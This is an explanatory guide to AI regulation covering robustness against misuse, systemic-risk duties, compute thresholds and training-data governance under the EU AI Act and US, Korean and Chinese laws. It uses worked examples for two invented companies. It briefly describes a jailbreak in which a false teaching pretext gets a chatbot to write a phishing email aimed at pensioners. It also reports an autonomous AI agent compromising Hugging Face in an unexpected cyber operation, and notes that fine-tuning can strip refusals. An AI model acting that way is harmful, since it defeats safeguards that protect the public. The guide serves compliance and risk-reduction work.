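# Regulatory requirements for AI model robustness against misuse, systemic risk identification and data governance

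## The three duties and the laws that impose them

Laws in the European Union, China, South Korea and some US states regulate companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models. The laws differ widely in reach and detail, but most of their requirements for developers fall under three duties. Developers must make their models resist misuse and faults, identify and reduce the large-scale risks the models could cause, and control the training data. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, covers all three duties in the most detail. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks and go into many different products.

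### What a company must do

The duty of robustness requires a developer to look for ways to trick its model into causing harm before criminals find them, and to add safeguards against them. For example, a chatbot trained to refuse to help with fraud might decline to write an email that tricks pensioners into giving up their bank details, but then write it when the user claims to teach a fraud-awareness course and to need a realistic sample. The developer can train the model further on what to refuse, filter requests and answers, or limit who gets access. Robustness also covers unintended problems, such as a corrupted input or a failed component.

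Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Weak safeguards can bring a general image tool under the ban even if its maker never intended such images, according to the law firm William Fry in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). The ban applies if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without much technical work and the tool lacks adequate safeguards. The firm thinks a company that relied only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate.

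Systemic risk concerns harm on a larger scale. For example, a model that can find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them could let a person with modest skills attempt a large cyberattack that once took a team of specialists. The duty requires the developer to find out whether its model has such abilities and to limit the danger before release. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that an AI agent running on two OpenAI models had already compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and described it as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation.

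Robustness and systemic risk overlap, since a criminal who gets past a model's refusals can use it to cause a disaster as well as to commit petty fraud. But teams test robustness by trying to break a safeguard, whereas they assess systemic risk by starting with a harm, such as a cyberattack on many hospitals at once, and working out what the model could contribute to it.

The data duty applies even when nobody attacks the system. If a company trains a hiring tool on ten years of its own recruitment records, and its managers mostly hired men in those years, the tool can learn to mark women down while working as designed. A rejected applicant has little chance of proving this. As the European Commission notes in *AI Act*, people often cannot find out why an AI system made a particular decision, which makes unfair treatment in hiring hard to detect. The law therefore applies to the training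 data itself. Data governance, the usual name for this duty, also covers where the data came from, whether the company had the right to use it, and whether anyone has tampered with it.

### Models and systems

The AI Act divides these duties between models and systems, and much of the Act is hard to follow without that distinction. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents for definitions of the two terms, found them inconsistent, and proposed its own. For today's neural networks, a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that arranges them. A system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. ChatGPT, for example, was a system that combined the model GPT-3.5 with an interface people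 could type into.

Regulating models separately from the systems built on them makes practical sense. One general-purpose model may end up in thousands of products. Its developer knows how it was trained but cannot foresee every use, while a company that builds a hiring tool on it knows the use but usually had no part in the training. The Act gives each company the duties it can carry out. It calls both companies providers, its term for anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name.

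Articles 53 and 55 apply to models. Every provider of a general-purpose model falls under the European Commission's *Article 53*, which requires four things:

- technical documentation, including the results of tests
- information for companies that build the model into their own systems
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- a public summary of the content used for training

Open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information requirements unless they carry systemic risk. Article 55 imposes further duties on systemic-risk models, which are the most capable general-purpose models.

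Articles 10 and 15 apply to high-risk systems, which are either systems for uses the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring and credit scoring, or safety parts of regulated products. Article 10 requires providers to develop these systems on data that meet set quality criteria. The European Commission's *Article 15* uses "robustness" more narrowly than everyday language does, to cover errors, faults and inconsistencies. It covers attacks under cybersecurity, including tampering with training data and inputs designed to make the model fail. A 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

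The data duty therefore differs between high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Under Article 10, the provider of a hiring tool must check that its data are good enough for the purpose. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must record what data it used, publish a summary and respect copyright, but the article sets no standard for data quality.

In real disputes, the model and the system can be hard to separate. Sun and colleagues discuss a Chinese criminal case over AlienChat, a chat application that produced obscene material. The court blamed the application's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the components they had added led the model to produce the material. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023, partly because of the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, and lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the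 service. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have remained embedded in the model, where changes to the service could not remove it.

AI agents carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as a system, so the European Commission advises that both sets of rules apply to it.

### What Article 55(1) requires

Article 55(1), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, sets out the core duties for systemic-risk models in four points. Point (a) requires providers to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of this evaluation, they must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to make the model behave in ways its provider forbids. Point (b) requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union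 level", along with their sources. This duty is much broader than testing because the risks may arise from how the provider develops or releases the model, or from how people use it.

Point (c) requires the provider to keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models. Point (d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Security helps prevent misuse because someone who steals the model's parameters can run it without the provider's filters and train away its refusals.

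The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, give some of the reasoning. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* prints two of them beside the article. Recital 114 calls for evaluation, particularly before a model first goes on the market, and allows internal or independent external testing. Recital 115 covers serious incidents that a model causes despite efforts to prevent them. Neither these recitals nor the article specifies how much testing is enough, or how low a risk must be before a provider may release the model.

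### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is meant to supply that missing detail. Independent experts drafted it over nine months with comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It is voluntary and has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only systemic-risk models. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's drafters wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

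The Safety and Security chapter is the longest, with ten commitments, while the others have one each. A provider first writes a Framework, which sets out how it will assess and limit systemic risk across its models. For each model it then identifies the risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards or security measures and assesses the risks again. Before release it sends the AI Office a Model Report with the results and its reasons for going ahead. The remaining commitments cover responsibility within the company, incident reports and record-keeping. Although the chapter applies to models and not to systems, under its recitals an assessment should also cover the software likely to surround the model, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee it.

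Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Kroet (2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI is listed separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), xAI called the copyright provisions an over-reach and other parts harmful to innovation.

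Meta has not signed any part of the Code. In July 2026 it announced that it would sign a different EU code with a similar name, which deals with labelling AI-generated content (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*).

A company must comply with the Act whether or not it signs the Code. Meta must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies with whichever articles apply to its models, and xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. Signatories can show compliance with less paperwork and, the Commission promises, more legal certainty.

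The Code's stated objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, say that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A provider could therefore carry out every measure in the Code and still be found in breach of the Act. Some commentators have overstated the Code's legal effect. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume a signatory complies. Article 55(2) reserves that presumption for European harmonised standards, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge correctly explains in *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

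### Laws outside the EU

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, also signed in 2025, imposes similar duties on large developers.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires risk management throughout the life of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. It sets separate duties for "high-impact" uses such as hiring and lending.

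China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services of 2023. They require companies that offer such services to the public to use lawful training data, improve its quality and prevent prohibited content. Services able to influence public opinion must also go through a security assessment.

| Law | Resist misuse and faults | Find large-scale risks | Control training data |
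|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, all general-purpose models | No general duty | No | Records, copyright policy, public summary |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Adversarial testing, safeguards, security | Yes | Same as for all general-purpose models |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Only the risks of the particular system | Quality and bias |
| California, SB 53 | As part of the plan against catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
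| New York, RAISE Act | As part of the plan against catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Through risk management | Yes, for the largest models | Limited; an outline of the data for high-impact uses |
| China, Interim Measures | Mainly against prohibited content | In part, through the security assessment | Lawful sources and quality |

### Why the law relies on evaluation

To learn how an AI model behaves, someone has to run it and observe what it does. Its parameters are billions of numbers, and neither the regulator nor the company that trained the model can tell from reading them whether it will help a fraudster.

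Doing this in a structured way is called evaluation. Testers may ask the model a fixed set of questions and score the answers, or give it a task such as breaking into a practice computer network. Others spend days trying to get it to comply with requests it normally refuses. Uplift studies compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The Code relies on such tests throughout a model's life. It provides for light, often automated checks at set points during development and a full assessment before release.

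Most of this work happens inside the companies, because they have the models, the computing power and the staff. In July 2026 the AI Office's safety team had 38 people, according to a Commission official whom Soares quoted. The Office mostly receives the company's own account of tests that the company chose and ran. A tester who gets a model to write the fraudulent email proves that the weakness exists, but if every tester fails, the company has learned only that those people did not find a way with the time and methods they had.

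## Working out which duties apply to a company

To work out which duties apply to it, a company has to answer five questions in order: whether its product is a model or a system, whether the company is the provider, whether the product passes a threshold in any of the laws, whether an exemption applies, and when the duties begin. An early mistake makes the later answers unreliable. For instance, a company that wrongly thinks it is a customer of somebody else's model will never check the thresholds.

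This section uses two invented companies as examples. Alder, in California, earns $800 million a year. It is about to train a language model, which it will offer worldwide as a chatbot and as a component for other companies' products. Birch, in Germany, wants to fine-tune Alder's model (train it further on a smaller dataset) and sell the result as a tool that ranks job applicants.

### Is it a model or a system?

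The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model has no numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and the total number used in training is the model's training compute.

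Developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a model with one billion parameters, though parameter count is only a rough guide to training compute. Of the eight models the Commission examined to set the threshold, the largest, with 3.8 billion parameters, fell below it. One with only 600 million exceeded it because its developer had trained it on far more text.

The number is also only a guide. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even at 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines do not bind companies, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

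For systems, duties depend more on intended purpose than on size, and the provider largely sets that purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 could bring general assistants into the high-risk category. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. If Alder advertises its chatbot as help with any office task, the chatbot could therefore count as high-risk hiring software.

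Birch's tool is high-risk in any case, because employers will rely mainly on its scores when they choose whom to interview. A tool that only spotted discriminatory wording in job adverts would not be high-risk. The Act also exempts systems that do purely preparatory work, such as pointing a recruiter to relevant data, although their providers must still register them. Under the draft, recommending or evaluating a candidate does not count as preparatory work.

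### Who is the provider?

Alder is the provider of its model because it develops the model and offers it in the EU under its own name. If it had paid a contractor to build the model, it would still be the provider. Its location in California makes no difference, except that it must appoint a representative in the EU before release.

The Commission counts almost any way of supplying a model to EU customers as placing it on the market, including downloads, online access and apps that contain the model. It also counts internal use if the company needs the model to provide a service to others or if the use affects people's rights in the EU. A company that never sells its model may therefore still be a provider.

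A developer can stay outside the Act by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market. But if a customer obtains the model outside the EU, builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU, the European Commission regards the customer as the model's provider. The customer would then have to document and assess a model without having seen how it was trained, so Birch should first check Alder's licence terms.

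### Calculating training compute

The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Alder's model will have 400 billion parameters, and Alder will train it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training a large language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token: about two when the model makes a prediction and four when the training process works out how to correct the parameters. The estimate is therefore:

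6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Alder's model is well over the EU threshold. The formula works for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time and need a different calculation.

The guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. If Alder runs 16,000 chips at 40% of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, it will reach 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in about 66 days. A reviewer can use one method to check the other. If the estimate from chip records is twice the result from the formula, the company has probably left some training out.

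Companies are most likely to make mistakes when deciding which compute to count. They must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including later fine-tuning by the provider. When a developer uses a model to write private training material, it must also count the compute used to generate material it discards. If Alder generates 100 billion tokens this way and keeps the best tenth, all 100 billion count. At about two operations per parameter per token, they add 8 × 10^22 FLOP, which leaves the rounded total unchanged. Alder may leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training separate models that score its model's answers.

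The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, as long as the company records its method and assumptions. An error of that size would not matter to Alder. But a company that expects to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP could already be over the threshold. Further training after release could also take it over, so it has to keep tracking its compute.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

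A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate their compute before the main training run. Alder must therefore notify the Commission before it has a working model. It uses a secure platform called EU SEND to report its compute to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at the number.

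According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties for systemic-risk models begin when the model meets the threshold. At a steady pace, Alder will reach it a little over a quarter of the way through training, so a risk assessment started in the weeks before launch would be late.

Alder can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. It must prove either that the model does not match the most advanced models, using actual or forecast test results, or that the model poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission regards a dangerous model with good safeguards as a systemic-risk model whose provider is meeting its duties. The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it tells Alder, though it can reopen the case if the facts change.

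The comparison changes as leading models improve. A model that matched the leaders in 2024 may be ordinary now, so a company could lose the argument one year and win it later with a similar model.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

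### Thresholds outside the EU

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Its heaviest duties, including the published safety plan, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to use the same two figures. The earlier version used a threshold of $100 million in spending on computing power instead of a revenue threshold.

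South Korea also sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, with further conditions on how advanced the system is and how widely it could harm people. China's Interim Measures have no compute threshold and do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

| Law | Test | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose model | Wide range of tasks; as a guide, more than 10^23 FLOP | 2 August 2025 |
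| AI Act, systemic-risk model | More than 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk system for a listed use | Intended purpose | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk system in a regulated product | Safety function in the product | 2 August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | 1 January 2026 |
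| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, largest models | At least 10^26 FLOP, with further conditions | 22 January 2026 |
| China, Interim Measures | Generative AI service open to the public | 15 August 2023 |

Alder's revenue is high enough for the American laws to apply, but its compute is only about a third of what they require. The model therefore falls outside the frontier rules of Alder's home state, although it is a systemic-risk model in the EU. China's rules would apply only if Alder opened its chatbot to the public there.

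The US federal government has tried to remove the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considers too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a company should plan to comply with SB 53 and the RAISE Act unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

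### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

Birch is the provider of its hiring tool. It becomes the provider of a general-purpose model as well only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the European Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

A third of the compute used to train Alder's model is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Birch plans to train on 2 billion tokens of recruitment records. If it updates all 400 billion parameters, it will use 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^9) = 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/2,500 of that amount. Birch would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If Birch did not know Alder's figure and could not estimate it, it would use a third of the 10^25 threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and its planned training would still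 be far below that.

CMS's *General-purpose AI models* also classes a company as a system provider in a similar case, where the company lightly fine-tunes a model and sells a chatbot under its own brand. If Birch did become a model provider, its model documentation would cover only its own changes. But it would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models, because Alder's model is one.

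The one-third test can miss changes that matter for misuse, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, which may change its risk a great deal with very little compute. The FAQ presents the fraction almost as a fixed rule, but in the guidelines it is only an indication of whether the change is significant. A company that removes safeguards with little compute should not assume that the fraction protects it. Birch, whose changes are innocent, would still be wise to check that its fine-tuning has not accidentally weakened the refusals.

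It can be unclear who made the modification. If Birch uploads its records and Alder runs the fine-tuning on its own computers, Alder keeps control of the parameters. The Commission treats this control as an important factor and decides case by case.

### The open-source exemption

The open-source exemption frees a provider from the documentation and information duties and from appointing an EU representative. The provider must still have a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content, because publishing a model's parameters does not reveal what it was trained on. Releasing its model as open source would not exempt Alder from any of these duties, because the exemption does not cover systemic-risk models.

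Many models that people call open do not qualify. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and pass on the model, and the provider must publish the parameters, the architecture and information on use. A research-only licence does not meet these conditions, nor does one that requires companies to buy a separate licence once they have a certain number of users. The licence may include narrow, proportionate limits on dangerous uses.

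The provider must not charge for the model either. The Commission also counts it as charging when the provider offers the model only through a website that carries paid advertising, and usually when it requires users to provide personal data. The provider may still offer optional paid support.

### From what date?

Providers of general-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 must comply from the start. For older models, the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give 2 August 2027 as the deadline. The Commission regards everything from the main training run onwards as the life of one model, so a provider that updates its own older model normally keeps the 2027 deadline.

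The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for listed uses, such as Birch's hiring tool, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for safety parts of regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028.

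If Birch sells its tool before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once Birch significantly changes the tool's design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then change little. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The Omnibus also narrowed the group of products that count. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only makes a machine more efficient or convenient does not qualify.

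### Is compute a good test?

The main argument for using compute is that a company can know the figure before training begins, as Alder did. Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, and the results then depend on how hard the testers tried. Compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that a company can calculate from its own records and a regulator can check.

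But the threshold measures the compute used to train a model, and the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code was written with 5 to 15 providers in mind. In a statement printed with it, its drafters worried that the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover too many models, citing estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, create a fast way to contest the presumption, or add tests of capability. The Act already allows the Commission to change the threshold.

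Raising the threshold would create the opposite problem, because developers need less compute to reach the same level of ability as algorithms improve. If the EU adopted the American and South Korean figure of 10^26 FLOP, a model could match the leading models and still fall outside the presumption. Alder's model, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall outside it however capable it was.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, adds to the problem. The smaller model can inherit much of the larger one's ability, but the European Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model.

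On balance, the EU's low threshold seems the better choice because its errors are easier to correct. A company above the threshold must notify the Commission and can then argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission has to find any dangerous model below the threshold itself before designating it, because the company has no duty to notify.

### Online compliance checkers

Many companies start with a free online tool that takes details of their product and lists which parts of the AI Act apply. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these tools, including the Commission's own. They also ran six invented cases, including a CV-screening tool and a provider of a general-purpose model, through the eight tools that work as questionnaires, and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

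The tools most often covered how to classify products by risk. Ten of the 12 covered prohibited and high-risk uses, and nine covered the classification of systemic-risk models. Only four or five covered each of the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as data governance and robustness, and six covered the duties for systemic-risk models. These counts measure only which topics the tools raise, because Tao and colleagues did not work out the correct legal answer for every case.

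The reports often left out facts that should be established first. Only four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that identified the company's role, and only two, the Commission's checker and TÜV's Risk Navigator, established whether the product was a model or a system. From a report that leaves these out, Birch could learn that its tool is high-risk but not which duties are its own and which are Alder's.

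None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. A chatbot-based checker classified the same case as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer after the user objected. Tao and colleagues recommend using the tools only for initial orientation. A company that keeps a checker's report on file should also record its own reasons, including the compute calculation, the intended purpose and the basis for any exemption, because a reviewer can check those against the facts.

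## Checking training data for quality, bias and tampering

Birch's hiring tool is high-risk, so Birch has to show that the recruitment records it trains on are good enough for that purpose. The duty starts in December 2027, but a company cannot easily reconstruct where a dataset came from years after collecting it, so Birch needs to document its data from the first record it collects. Alder has no such quality duty for its general-purpose model. If Alder signs the Code, it must check its training data for signs of tampering, and it may choose to remove dangerous material.

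### Article 10 step by step

Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to training data, validation data (used to adjust a model during development) and testing data (used for an independent check before release). It lists eight practices, which a company can work through roughly in order.

Design choices come first, and the main one for Birch is what the tool should predict. Cleaning the data later will not repair a bad choice of target. A tool that predicts whom past managers hired will copy their habits. Predicting who performed well after a year is closer to what employers want, but performance records exist only for people who were hired.

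Birch then records where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. A person who sent a CV to a bakery chain in 2019 was applying for a job, so Birch also needs a basis in data protection law for using it to train an AI tool.

Labelling and cleaning need written instructions. Birch can have two recruiters separately label the same few hundred applications and measure how often they agree, since frequent disagreement means the label is vague. Cleaning can introduce bias. If Birch deletes every CV with a gap in the dates, it removes many applicants who took time off to raise children.

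The company must also state its assumptions about what the data measure, for example that a manager's rating after one year reflects ability. A reviewer who sees the assumption in writing can ask for evidence.

Next, Birch assesses whether it has enough suitable data. If only 300 of the two million applications are for nursing jobs, the tool has little basis for ranking nurses.

Under Article 10, the examination for bias covers effects on health, safety and fundamental rights, as well as unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. If employers interview only the people the tool ranks highly, next year's records will contain no evidence about anyone else. Birch must then take measures to detect, prevent and reduce the biases it finds. Finally, it must identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. If it can't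 find enough nursing records, it could exclude nursing from the tool's intended purpose.

The data must also suit the place where the tool will operate and the people there. In Germany, school grades run from 1 (the best) to 6, while in Spain the best grade is 10. A tool trained only on German records could classify an excellent Spanish applicant as failing.

Birch has no access to the text Alder used to train the underlying model. The AI Act deals with this through contracts. Under the Omnibus, as adopted by the European Parliament and Council, Birch and Alder must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help Alder will provide so that Birch can comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Omnibus also made breaches of this duty subject to fines. Birch should negotiate the agreement before it buys,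 because it will have less leverage afterwards.

A system that involves no training, such as one that scores applicants by fixed rules, must meet the data requirements only for its testing data.

### "To the best extent possible"

Under Article 10(3), datasets must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The Commission's 2021 proposal required data to be free of errors and complete without qualification, a standard no large dataset meets. The phrase "to the best extent possible" most naturally applies only to errors and completeness, so Birch cannot excuse irrelevant data by arguing that it did its best, although "sufficiently" leaves some room on representativeness.

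The phrase sets a standard of effort, and a company can meet it only if it knows how many errors its data contains. Suppose Birch draws 400 records at random, has two recruiters check them against the original files, and finds 24 wrong labels, or 6%. Allowing for chance, the rate in the full dataset is probably between about 4% and 8%. If 15 of the 24 came from one branch that scanned its paper files badly, Birch can correct that branch's records at modest cost and would struggle to justify not doing so. The other errors may be so scattered that finding them would mean rechecking every record. In that case, Birch can leave them if it records the error rate, the cost of going further and a test of how much the errors change the rankings.

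A reviewer should be suspicious of a file that reports no errors, because it usually means that nobody looked.

### A bias check on 200 applicants

Birch sets aside 200 old applications, half from men and half from women, and runs the finished tool on them. Past recruiters had rated each applicant suitable or unsuitable.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Rated suitable by recruiters | 50 | 30 |
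| Suitable and shortlisted by the tool | 40 | 24 |
| Unsuitable and shortlisted by the tool | 5 | 7 |
| Total shortlisted | 45 | 31 |

One common measure, demographic parity, compares the share of each group that the tool selects. The tool selects 45% of the men and 31% of the women, so the women's rate is 69% of the men's. That is well below the 80% that American regulators have long used as a rough warning level.

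Another measure, equal opportunity, compares the share of suitable applicants shortlisted from each group. The tool shortlists 40 of 50 suitable men and 24 of 30 suitable women, which is 80% in both cases, so by this measure it treats men and women alike. It also wrongly shortlists 10% of the unsuitable applicants in each group.

The disagreement follows from arithmetic. If *s* is the share of a group rated suitable, *T* the share of suitable people shortlisted and *F* the share of unsuitable people shortlisted, then:

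selection rate = *s* × *T* + (1 − *s*) × *F*

For men this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and for women 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. When *T* and *F* are the same for both groups but *s* differs, the selection rates must differ unless the tool shortlists suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate. To equalise the rates by shortlisting more women, Birch would have to add 14. Only six suitable women are not already on the shortlist, so at least eight of those added would be women whom the recruiters rated unsuitable.

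Birch's choice of measure depends on whether it can trust the ratings. Suppose it hides the names and asks a new panel to rate everyone again. The panel agrees with the original ratings of the men but finds that 20 of the 70 women rated unsuitable were suitable, and the tool had shortlisted only four of those 20. The tool therefore chose 28 of the 50 suitable women, or 56%, compared with 80% of suitable men. It had appeared to satisfy equal opportunity perfectly because the labels used to calculate that measure were biased.

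Deleting the column that records sex would not have helped much, since career breaks, hobbies and first names also reveal it. Birch could correct the labels, collect more applications from women or give the existing ones more weight in training, then repeat the check on applications it has not used before.

Two hundred applicants are also too few to settle the matter. With 30 suitable women in the original ratings, an observed tie at 80% is compatible with a true gap of up to about 18 percentage points in either direction. Article 10 doesn't specify a fairness measure or a minimum sample size. A sensible file includes both measures, their margins of error, and an explanation of which measure guided the decision.

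### When a company may use sensitive data

Birch can compare men and women under ordinary data protection rules, but comparing ethnic groups requires data that EU law protects more strictly. These "special categories" cover ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade-union membership, health, sexual orientation, and genetic and biometric data, but not sex or age.

The Omnibus moved the permission to use such data for bias checks from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may use the data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The new article extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, where the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. It does not require these additional groups to check for bias.

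All of them must meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- technical limits prevent reuse, and the company applies strong security and privacy measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes
- only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access
- no other party receives or sees the data
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
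- its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do

The permission has applied since the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, so Birch can use it now to prepare for 2027. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies had urged lawmakers to limit the permission to what is strictly necessary. The final text includes that limit.

Two conditions make independent checking harder. The ban on access by other parties, read literally, would stop Birch from giving the data to an outside auditor. The other condition requires Birch to delete the data, after which nobody can repeat the test, so Birch should keep the code, the group totals and the results, as long as the totals are not so small that they identify people.

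### European standards on data quality and bias

Companies had expected technical standards to specify how to measure compliance with Article 10. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is preparing prEN 18284 on datasets and prEN 18283 on bias. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed both as under development in July. In October 2025, the standards bodies decided to speed up the work. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in its public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and comments received in the enquiry are held for the next version. The first edition may therefore contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

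Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Commission has since published the reference to the first harmonised standard under the Act. That standard covers quality management, and no company can yet rely on a harmonised standard for its data.

The drafts show what companies will have to measure. The dataset standard defines metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards body DIN. The bias standard covers design choices in the algorithm as well as data, according to the page's entry for a draft dated November 2026.

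*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, a set of slides by the working group's convenor, Davenport (2025), gives more detail. The outline of the dataset standard at that time followed a dataset from planning to retirement. It had separate parts on poisoning and bias for raw data and for labels, and it required testing data to be independent of training data in meaning. For Birch, this would rule out testing the tool on a lightly reworded copy of a CV it had trained on. The outline of the bias standard had a heading for measures of bias, and Davenport noted beside it that help was welcome. The group was not standardising the permission to use sensitive data, partly because nobody knew how to standardise "strictly necessary".

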